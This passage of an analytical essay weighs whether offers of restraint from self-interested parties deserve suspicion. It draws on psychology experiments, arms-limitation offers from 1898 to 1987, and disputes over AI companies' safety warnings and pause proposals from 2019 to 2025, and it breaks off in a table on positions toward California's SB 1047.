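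A detailed plan should also reduce the discount, because a listener who knows exactly who must stop, for how long and under what inspection has less need of the author's name as a clue. When the wording is vague, the name helps the listener interpret it. For example, "reasonable inspections" probably means something weaker when it comes from a government that dislikes inspectors. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people read the terms of a proposal differently depending on its author. If they do, part of the devaluation comes from interpretation, which may still be mistaken but could be corrected by clearer drafting.

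Changing only the name on a plan can't separate inference from prejudice, because both predict that people will rate an adversary's plan lower. A better experiment would tell all participants the full consequences of the terms and vary only the proposer's name. Another would reveal that the proposer drew the plan by lot from a list that included some plans harmful to the proposer, so the choice would not be evidence of the proposer's interests. If participants still rated the adversary's plan lower, that would be hard to defend as inference about the plan's value. They could still reasonably doubt that an adversary would comply, so the researchers would have to ask separately about the fairness of the terms and the chance of cheating.

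The games do provide a correct answer to compare with people's judgments, since the experimenters know the true number and the sender's bias. In Cai and Wang's experiment, receivers believed senders too much, which is the opposite of reactive devaluation. This doesn't show that people trust political enemies too much, but it does mean that a speaker's interest alone isn't enough reason to assume listeners will discount the speaker's claims too heavily.

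This distinction affects whether a neutral institute should announce a plan that a company or government wrote. If listeners discount a rival's plan purely out of prejudice, a neutral name corrects their error. But if they are drawing an inference from who wrote it, hiding the author deprives them of information they would have been right to use. An institute that has examined and rewritten the terms itself avoids this problem, because its support is then evidence in its own right.

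### How opponents explain each other's motives

An accusation of self-interest is a claim about motive, and the best evidence on how opponents judge each other's motives comes from *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014). The researchers asked people how much each side in a conflict was motivated by love for its own group and how much by hatred of the other. In the first of five studies, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated either their own party or the other one. Participants' own party averaged 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hate, while the opposing party averaged 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hate.

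A survey of 497 Israelis showed the same reversal. The 1,266 Palestinians surveyed in the West Bank and Gaza rated Israelis much higher for hate than for love, but rated their own side almost equally on the two, at 3.34 for love and 3.29 for hate.

These answers can't all be right, since each side describes itself more kindly than its opponents do. But the surveys don't show whether people are too harsh on their opponents, too generous to themselves, or both. Waytz and colleagues therefore use "bias" to mean a tendency in the answers, not an error.

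In their last study, they offered some of the 331 Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. Without the offer, people rated their opponents 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love. With it, the ratings were 4.35 and 4.70. If the harsher answers had been everyone's best estimate, paying for accuracy shouldn't have changed them. This is stronger evidence of distorted judgment than the experiments that only change a proposal's author. It isn't conclusive, because people paid for accuracy may have reported whatever they expected the researchers to mark as correct, such as their opponents' flattering account of themselves.

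The payment raised optimism about resolving the conflict only modestly, from 3.14 to 3.52. Within that study, people who saw more hatred in their opponents were hardly less willing to negotiate with them. The link was clearer in a separate survey of 498 Israelis, where seeing Palestinians as hateful correlated with willingness to negotiate at −0.23. That corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in willingness, and it doesn't establish which attitude came first.

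The findings of Waytz and colleagues concern hatred, but AI companies are usually accused of greed, so the findings apply to them only by analogy. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner's 1998 experiments are closer to the AI case because they tested how much influence people think self-interest has. Participants overestimated how much a payment would affect their peers' willingness to give blood. They also expected smokers and non-smokers to disagree about smoking restrictions more than the two groups actually did.

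Someone who makes the same mistake about AI executives will underestimate how likely they are to be sincere, and so will demand too much evidence before believing a warning. But Miller and Ratner's results come from ordinary people with little at stake. An executive who owns many shares and answers to investors may well be more self-interested than a blood donor. The experiments are a reason to check a motive before asserting it, but they can't show how likely any particular chief executive is to be sincere.

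### From students to executives

The stakes in these games were far smaller than those in an AI pause. The Manchester players earned between £3.71 and £10.14 for less than an hour, and a broken promise cost the other player pennies. A developer that secretly kept training during a pause might gain billions of dollars. Promises broke down in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that a party's potential gain from cheating matters more than what it has said.

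Executives also deal with the same rivals repeatedly. The players in Barcelona and Manchester changed partners and didn't know who they were facing, so reputation couldn't affect their choices. Charness thought reputation might make cooperation easier outside the laboratory, but it could just as easily make cooperation harder for a company that has already dropped a public commitment.

Experience might change the results too. Charness suspected that sophisticated players would treat a promise the same whether the sender made it before or after choosing a move. A negotiator with a staff of analysts should quickly see that a cheat would make the same offer. Yet Cai and Wang's players didn't improve over 31 rounds, and nothing in these studies shows that a career in technology or diplomacy would stop people from believing too much or too little.

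The surveys have a different limitation. Waytz and colleagues used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, which are much better than student samples for learning what the public thinks. But they asked about private opinions, whereas an official who calls a rival's offer a trick is speaking publicly. The official may think the offer is fair and denounce it anyway, to get better terms or to please supporters. The accusation alone therefore doesn't show that the official is psychologically biased.

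Ordinary citizens' suspicions still constrain officials who need votes. In the survey of 498 Israelis, people who thought hatred drove Palestinian violence were somewhat less willing to vote for a peace deal and somewhat less likely to expect Palestinians to vote for one. A president who trusted a rival's offer to pause AI could likewise struggle to get it approved if voters suspected the rival's motives.

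## Historical record: arms-limitation offers read as tricks, 1898 to 1987

Governments accused each other of making dishonest offers to limit arms long before anyone proposed an AI pause. Rivals could only guess at the proposer's motives at the time, but historians can now check some of those guesses against cables, memoirs and intelligence assessments.

### The Tsar's freeze, 1898

On 24 August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, handed foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a note deploring "excessive armaments". The text in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* credits the initiative to the "magnanimous and humanitarian views" of Tsar Nicholas II. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, points out that Russia wanted only to stop the growth of arms, leaving existing forces and the balance of power unchanged.

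A freeze would have suited Russia. Germany and France were buying quick-firing field guns, which could shoot several times faster than older artillery. Russia expected Austria-Hungary to buy them too and could not easily afford to keep up. Its war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, had first thought of a private deal with Austria-Hungary in which both countries would do without the new guns. A historian quoted by Econlib says that the finance minister, Count Witte, pushed the Tsar and Muraviev into the wider appeal because of "very realistic considerations".

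The financial motive was public by December 1898, when The Spectator passed on a report from the *Times* correspondent in St Petersburg that new demands for military spending had shocked the Tsar. One estimate put the cost of quick-firing guns at £12 million, which the magazine thought exaggerated. The correspondent also said that a banker's book on Russia's wasteful naval spending had greatly impressed the Tsar, so conviction and money may both have played a part.

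Realists doubted the Tsar's motives, according to EBSCO's *First Hague Peace Conference*, but 26 states sent delegates to The Hague in 1899. Russia proposed that they freeze the size of their armies and military budgets for five years, excluding colonial troops. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that Germany could afford its army and that troop numbers were a poor measure of strength because they left out factors such as railways. Russia could have kept building railways toward its western border throughout the freeze, so this was a good objection to the terms whatever the Tsar's motives were.

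The delegates resolved only that limits on military spending would be desirable. They did agree on rules of war and a court of arbitration, subjects that Muraviev had added to the program in a circular that January, as *The Disarmament Scheme* reported. Istyagin, a Russian historian, writes that Russia benefited politically and in propaganda, then dropped its arms proposal when other states resisted. Russia soon bought quick-firing guns of its own. After Japan defeated it in 1905, Russia had to rebuild its forces, and the Tsar opposed any attempt to limit armaments.

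As its rivals suspected, Russia supported a freeze only while it was useful. But that doesn't mean Russia would have cheated. A country that can't afford new guns has a strong reason to keep an agreement not to buy them, at least until its finances improve.

### Churchill's naval holiday, 1912 and 1913

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed that Britain and Germany take a year's "holiday" from building battleships. If Germany did not build the three it was due to start in 1913, Britain would not build the five it planned in reply. In October 1913 he offered to delay four British ships by a year if Germany delayed two. The International Churchill Society (2015) counts three such public offers before 1914 and says that Churchill also pressed privately for negotiations.

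Britain had the larger navy, so the obvious charge was that it wanted to freeze its lead. Both of these offers would have frozen it, but without a holiday Britain would have built two more ships than Germany and extended its lead. A German admiral who believed that Britain would build all its planned ships should therefore have preferred the holiday. One who thought Britain was running out of money should have refused, because the holiday would have saved Britain from a race it was about to lose.

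The details of Britain's 1913 offer gave Germany better grounds for complaint. The offer excluded battleships that Canada might pay for, so Britain could have gained ships during the pause in building. The German navy also built to a timetable fixed by law, and a year's gap would have given the law's critics in parliament a chance to challenge it.

Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word in response to Churchill's offer that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. The Taranaki Daily News (1913), a New Zealand paper, reported that Berlin's *Lokal-Anzeiger* had called the idea utopian. Another German writer mocked Churchill's "brazen face", and critics warned of a crisis in the shipbuilding industry. When Churchill repeated the offer, it caused indignation in some Berlin circles and drew little interest in the rest, according to a British correspondent quoted in *A Naval Holiday*.

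British officials also distrusted Germany. When a German journal published a friendly article early in 1913, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote that Germany's real policy was to separate Britain from France and Russia.

Even a refusal helped Churchill defend a large building program to colleagues who wanted to spend less. The private approaches are the best evidence that he also wanted an agreement, because they could not impress voters. The International Churchill Society, which is devoted to his memory and so is not a neutral source, describes his hope as earnest.

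The holiday never took place. Germany shifted money from its navy to its army after 1912, which eased the naval race without any agreement, but the two countries were at war by August 1914.

### Hughes's list of ships, 1921

A naval holiday became possible nine years after Churchill's first offer, when the United States proposed one in much more detail. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by calling for 66 ships to be scrapped. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) says these included the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* and four British battleships not yet under construction.

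Hughes also wanted the three main naval powers to stop building large warships for ten years. According to The Spectator (1921), Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10. When building resumed, no ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Britain and the United States could each have 500,000 tons of these ships, and Japan 300,000.

The United States offered to scrap 30 ships, compared with 19 for Britain and 17 for Japan. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* noted that some of the unfinished American ships were already 60 to 80 percent complete.

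The sacrifice was smaller than it looked, because Congress was reluctant to pay for finishing those ships. In return, the United States would match Britain, the leading naval power for over a century, without outbuilding it, and would hold Japan to 60 percent of the American total when Japan wanted 70. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables and learned during the conference that Tokyo would accept 60 percent if it had to, so Hughes held out for 60.

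Anyone looking for self-interest in Hughes's plan could have found plenty. But *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921), published in a Portland newspaper the morning after he presented it, reported that Japan's Admiral Kato had praised the plan and passed it to his naval experts.

Hughes's speech was not a costly signal in the strict sense, since the United States would scrap nothing unless the others agreed. But each government could judge the bargain from the list of ships, without forming a view of Hughes's character, and could later see whether the others had complied, because nobody could hide a battleship that took years to build. Britain and Japan also had little wish to continue an expensive race against a richer country.

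The three powers signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Naval officers criticized the treaty from the start, and competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired two years later. They had lasted about 15 years, even though every government had wanted them for its own advantage.

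### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On its behalf, the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere and inspect for violations. No country could use its UN veto to escape punishment. The United States would dispose of its bombs once this system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones.

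Each plan's order of steps favored the country that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) accepts that this might have locked in America's advantage, if only briefly. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

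The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a device for keeping the atomic monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Molotov's cables to Stalin to show how the Soviet position changed in private. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviets on this point, and suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals. Stalin agreed two days later. Because the concession was made to answer criticism in the debate, it is little evidence of whether Stalin would have let inspectors in.

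Other evidence suggests he wouldn't have. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb. Decades later, Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given it up. OSTI's *International Control* records that a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told an aide to Baruch that the Soviet Union was not interested in the proposals. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the Soviets demanded American disarmament first because they knew Washington would refuse. The Americans were therefore right to doubt the counterproposal.

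Soviet doubts about the American plan were also reasonable. The United States exploded two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Time's *International* reported that on the day Baruch spoke, delegates were already privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". According to Time's *Atomic Age*, Baruch nevertheless treated any suggested change as "an outrage and a sacrilege", which gave the Russians some slight ground for complaining of blackmail. A proposer who wants a deal will usually bargain over details, though Baruch may have believed that the plan would fail without the clause.

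In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, the US proposal for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Neither government would accept a period in which it was exposed and the other was not. Smaller steps taken by both sides at the same time would have shortened that period, but Gromyko's remark suggests that Stalin would have refused those too.

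### Nuclear test halts, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, as long as the United States and Britain did the same. It had just completed a large series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one and would have had to cancel it to join at once. President Dwight Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick.

The timing was self-serving, but the halt led to progress. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect tests. In August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. The later starting date removed the complaint that one side had finished its tests and the other hadn't, but it also gave everyone a reason to test quickly. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, and it, the United States and Britain all tested heavily until the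 deadline. The Soviet Union set off two more explosions just after it, and then all three countries stopped for almost three years.

This moratorium consisted of separate declarations, with no treaty and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union began testing again on 1 September 1961, and within two months it had set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. Soviet scientists must have spent months of the halt preparing a program of that size. The United States responded with small underground tests in September but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. A country that stops testing can fall behind if its rival has kept a test program ready to restart.

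The episode damaged the credibility of later offers. When Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1985, the White House replied that the Soviet Union had broken the earlier moratorium with "some 40 explosions over a period of several weeks" (Reagan Library, 1985). The statement did not mention that Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to test. Gorbachev had no part in the 1961 decision, so the precedent was weaker evidence about his intentions than about the reliability of unwritten moratoria.

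### Gorbachev's test halt, 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev announced on 29 July 1985 that Soviet nuclear testing would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained from testing, according to his statement in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Safronchuk and Gorbachev, 1985), sent to the United Nations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* had reported in April that Moscow credited a Washington arms-control group, the Center for Defense Information, with urging a moratorium.

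President Ronald Reagan refused to join the Soviet halt in nuclear testing on the grounds that the Soviet Union "is ahead of us" in modernizing its weapons, according to *Reagan not ready yet*. According to a British newsletter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, NATO officials thought Moscow had already finished the tests it needed for two new missiles. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* called the halt a political effort to embarrass the United States, made only after the Soviet Union had completed its tests for the year. Soviet spokesmen replied that their country had broken off an unfinished program and had tested about as often that year as the United States.

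On the day of Gorbachev's statement, Washington invited Soviet experts to measure an American nuclear test in Nevada with their own instruments. The Reagan Library (1985) text calls this invitation "unconditional". Like the openness Moscow offered, it fitted what the government offering it already wanted to do. It would have improved the checking of limits on the size of tests while letting the tests continue.

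The charge that the Soviet Union gave up nothing by halting its tests became less plausible over time. A country that had just finished its tests could easily stop for five months, but Gorbachev kept extending the halt, eventually to February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an American assessment, reported that some Soviet military and defense-industry officials thought Gorbachev's policies harmed their interests, and it listed the test moratorium among the causes of unease. Their unease suggests that the halt involved some sacrifice.

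The offer also served as propaganda. In August 1986 FBIS (1986), the US government's foreign broadcast monitoring service, concluded that the latest extension seemed designed mainly to play to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. This didn't make the offer insincere, because a leader who wants a test ban has good reason to seek support from the other side's public.

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he always believed that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda. But Reagan's first reaction, recorded in his diaries, was positive, and in private his administration studied the plan seriously. A public accusation of trickery may therefore not reflect what the accuser believes.

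### The seismic stations in Kazakhstan

American officials also objected that nobody could verify a test halt. In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors would be welcome to investigate suspected cheating. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the halt as a "mere propaganda ploy", suddenly began listening. Reagan suggested that experts from both sides meet to discuss verification, but he still did not want a complete ban.

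Private scientists went further than either government's diplomats. The American physicist von Hippel (2013), who took part, recalls that Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, suggested having a nongovernmental group check that the Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

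The first team was at work in Kazakhstan within two months. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep could detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons. The group expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. Many members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, disliked letting foreigners in without a matching American concession. The Americans had already arrived by the time Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead.

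Distant seismic stations could do much of the monitoring anyway. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from a Norwegian station that had detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometers away, during an earthquake elsewhere. Good data could also disprove a false accusation against a government. On 1 August 1986, a tremor near another Soviet test site, in an area with few earthquakes, raised suspicions of a secret test. Peter Smith reported in *Geosciences* that recordings from farther away showed it was an earthquake.

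The stations changed some minds in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but negotiators dropped the measure before it could become law. The NRDC linked the vote to its project, though it had an interest in saying so. The administration delayed visas for the Soviet scientists who were to visit Nevada, and would let them see the proposed sites there only if they also watched an American test.

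The administration would have kept testing even if its doubts about verification had been resolved. In its December 1985 statement, it had also said that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. An official gave the same reason in a Los Angeles Times report (1986) in December 1986, while American instruments were running in Kazakhstan. An accuser who raises doubts about verification should be able to say what it would do if those doubts were resolved.

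The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test. That December, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of land-based missiles and allowed inspectors on each other's territory. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 and the last American one in September 1992, after Congress attached a testing moratorium to a funding bill. Von Hippel thinks the stations showed that verification no longer ruled out a ban, but the Cold War had ended by 1992, which probably mattered more.

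### Actions, private words and public words

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) tested which signals governments notice, using over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin.

An April 2018 draft by Katagiri and Min explains the method. They collected 3,977 State Department cables reporting private conversations, 10,715 public statements from the Soviet side and 3,726 White House documents. They divided the texts into 300-word passages, classified about 1,900 by hand and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. The model classified passages from the cables and public statements by whether they expressed willingness to use force over Berlin, and passages from the White House documents by whether they showed that American officials were worried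 about that willingness. They also found 91 hostile acts in newspaper reports. Of these, 81 involved stopping or detaining military convoys and seven were nuclear or missile tests.

They then compared the weekly counts. In the draft, one more hostile act was associated with an eventual rise of about 12 to 16 percent in the number of worried White House documents. One more private threat from a senior Soviet official was associated with a rise of 5 to 8 percent. Public threats had no clear effect. The published version ranks the three in the same order.

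This fits poorly with the theory that leaders make their words credible by making public commitments that are hard to back out of. Katagiri and Min suggest that governments make thousands of public statements for many audiences, so foreign officials can't easily tell which ones are meant for them. Gorbachev's experience fits this explanation, since his public announcement in July got a flat refusal and his private letter in December got a conciliatory reply. But the letter also contained the new offer of inspections, so the warmer reply may have had nothing to do with privacy.

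The study is a limited guide to offers of restraint. It measured threats, and officials may treat reassurance differently because wrongly believing it has different consequences. Soviet signals and American worry rose in the same week, but that doesn't prove the signals caused the worry. The study also measured what influenced officials, not whether they judged correctly, and a vivid action can mislead them as easily as inform them. Its results still suggest that an AI company or government whose rivals distrust it would probably persuade them more by visibly changing what it does than by making another public appeal.

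### Timing, terms and checking

The table sets out the features of each offer that rivals could have judged without knowing the proposer's motives.

| Offer | Proposer's position | Restraint before rivals agreed | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1898 | Behind in artillery | None | Hard for armies and budgets | Refused |
| Britain, 1912 and 1913 | Ahead | None | Easy | Refused |
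| United States, 1921 | Likely to take the lead if it kept spending | None | Easy | Accepted, lasted about 15 years |
| United States, 1946 | Only country with the bomb | None | Required inspectors everywhere | Refused |
| Soviet Union, 1958 | Had just finished a test series | Six months without tests | Fairly easy, except for small underground tests | Joint halt of almost three years |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | Disputed | About 18 months without tests | Easier once seismologists arrived | Refused |

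Every proposer stood to gain, including the United States in 1921, so the charge of self-interest was at least partly true each time. Self-interest therefore can't explain why rivals accepted one offer and refused another. Rivals had better reasons for refusing when the terms left something out, such as Russia's railways or Canada's battleships.

The complaint about timing was fair in 1958, and the two sides dealt with it by choosing a later common date. An AI company that proposes a pause just after finishing a major training run invites the same objection. A common date would answer it but also encourage everyone to train as much as possible beforehand, unless the agreement limited that too.

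When one side stops first, its restraint is weak evidence of sincerity unless it lasts, as Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing did. Even 18 months without Soviet tests did not persuade the US government, which wanted to keep testing for its own reasons.

Verification helped most when a government was already willing to accept limits. The seismic stations gave members of Congress a reason to support a halt, but the Reagan administration still wanted to test. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others from outside their territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. AI developers could similarly begin by pausing the work that is easiest to observe, though they would then have a reason to shift to work that is harder to observe.

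We can't tell from these cases how often offers of restraint are honest. They are famous partly because people argued about them, and offers that rivals quietly accepted are less likely to be listed. Choosing other cases would also have made suspicion look more or less justified. In 1969, for example, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program, so a country that trusted its promise would have been badly wrong.

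The comparison with AI is weakest on detection. A battleship stands in a dockyard for years and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but a forbidden training run can look much like permitted computing in the same data center. A halt to nuclear tests also stopped an activity that earned no money. AI companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, and keep looking for better training methods unless the agreement covered research too.

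The danger is also different. Russia in 1898 and Britain in 1912 worried about their rivals' weapons, so stopping alone would have left them worse off. A developer that fears losing control of its own model has some reason to stop even if nobody follows. Governments can also order AI companies in their own countries to stop and punish those that don't, but in 1946 no authority could do that to the United States or the Soviet Union. Since no government has that power over another country's companies, a pause that included both American and Chinese developers would still face much of the problem that Baruch and Gromyko failed to solve.

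## AI companies' warnings and the replies to them, 2019 to 2025

By 2019, people were questioning whether AI companies' warnings were sincere. We know what the companies and their critics did after these older disputes, so we can check whether their positions followed their interests.

### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity-seeking

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI published only a version 8 percent of the full size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote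 the announcement.

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. Anima Anandkumar, who taught at Caltech and directed machine learning research at Nvidia, wrote that OpenAI was making research "more closed and inaccessible", according to a Verge article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted. Both critics' employers had a stake in the matter. Google, where Chollet worked, was developing its own language models, and Nvidia sells the chips that researchers use to train them. Still, outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's results, regardless of the critics' interests.

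OpenAI wanted coverage. It sent details in advance to selected journalists who agreed to hold their stories until a set time, which The Next Web considered normal practice. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that OpenAI had also let journalists use the model. Less than a month after the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would have to spend billions of dollars and set up a company that could take outside investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

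In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, the programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard (2019) considered what withholding the model would achieve. He estimated that another organization could build something similar for about $100,000, so the delay would give people a couple of months to prepare. It wouldn't stop a foreign government from using such a model for propaganda, and it would mainly shut out small organizations that might have helped build defenses. Howard couldn't decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

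By Howard's estimate, a competitor could copy OpenAI's model for $100,000. The model was therefore not much of a commercial lead, and OpenAI was more plausibly seeking publicity than trying to keep competitors out.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, others had published bigger models. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The nine months of studies with outside partners suggest that OpenAI wanted more than publicity, but it sacrificed little to carry them out.

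CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Each group's reaction matched its interests, since the researchers had lost access to a model and the policy specialists had gained a test case. One researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but he kept it private after talking to OpenAI and others.

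### The 2023 pause letter and Musk's new company

Four years later, Leahy was running an AI company called Conjecture and signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Kahn (2023) reported that Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, also signed it. The letter called for a pause of at least six months that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

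Elon Musk had the most obvious conflict of interest of the letter's signatories. The letter is dated 22 March 2023. A Nevada business filing shows that X.AI Corporation, with Musk as a director, was incorporated on 9 March, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023). Musk had also bought thousands of processors. In April, Silicon Republic relayed a Financial Times report that he was hiring AI researchers and talking to investors. OpenAI's lawyer brought up the letter when questioning Musk in court in 2026. Robertson (2026), covering the trial, wrote that Musk had signed shortly before incorporating the company, but the filing shows that the company already existed.

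The terms suited Musk because a ban on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI and perhaps a few others, while a company with no model could have gone on hiring staff and buying chips. Musk's foundation had also been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute.

But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a company that was behind its rivals. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but this seemed unrealistic, so he would build his own. That reasoning is consistent with either fearing AI or wanting to catch up. xAI trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 during the proposed six-month pause, but this doesn't reveal his motive, because the company wasn't yet able to. Its first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4.

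More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, and few of them had a company that would benefit. Yoshua Bengio, for example, was scientific director of Mila, an academic institute, and was not selling a competitor to GPT-4. Musk's interest is a good reason to give less weight to his signature, but not to Bengio's.

Sam Altman, whose company was ahead, didn't support the letter and said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. His reaction fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a leader that is pulling away loses by stopping, better than it fits the claim that leaders always want to freeze their lead.

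### Altman asks for licenses

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw licenses from companies that broke safety standards, and independent experts would audit compliance. Requiring a license would make it harder for new companies to compete with OpenAI, which could expect to get one.

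Altman also asked the senators not to burden small companies, researchers and open-source projects. But a startup that tried to match OpenAI would lose this exemption and need a license just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, testified beside Altman and also wanted a new agency. He had no leading AI company to protect, which suggests that support for the agency was not only a matter of corporate self-interest. Altman told the senators that he owned no shares in OpenAI. That removed one motive, though a chief executive can want his company to win for reasons other than money.

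The EU provides a better test of Altman's position because it was already writing a law. Within ten days of the hearing, he warned that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. In June, Time magazine published a document in which OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on future models and lighter rules on the kind it was already selling. Someone who feared only much more powerful AI might want the same rules, but they would also have cost OpenAI little.

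### Ng and LeCun accuse the large companies

At the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating this fear because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a few companies would control AI if they succeeded.

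Both accusers had interests of their own. Meta had released its Llama 2 model in July for anyone to download, so rules against open models would have damaged its strategy and protected the companies it was trying to undercut. Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies, and those companies could save money by building on free models.

Hassabis denied the charge in an interview with CNBC and said governments needed to start discussing superintelligence well before it arrived. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is hard to explain if large companies had simply invented the fear. But the companies could still use a sincere scientist's warning for their own purposes, much as Yandle's bootleggers relied on the Baptists.

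### SB 1047 as a test of the capture theory

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that gave people specific rules to support or oppose. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow written safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm.

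Opponents argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, because a developer might be liable for what other people did with them. If Ng and LeCun were right, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed such a bill.

| Party | Position on SB 1047 | What Ng and LeCun's charge predicts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google | Opposed | Support |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Support |
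| Meta | Opposed | Opposition |
| Investors in startups, such as Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Opposition |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported | Unclear, since xAI was large but new |
| Hinton and Bengio | Supported | No prediction |

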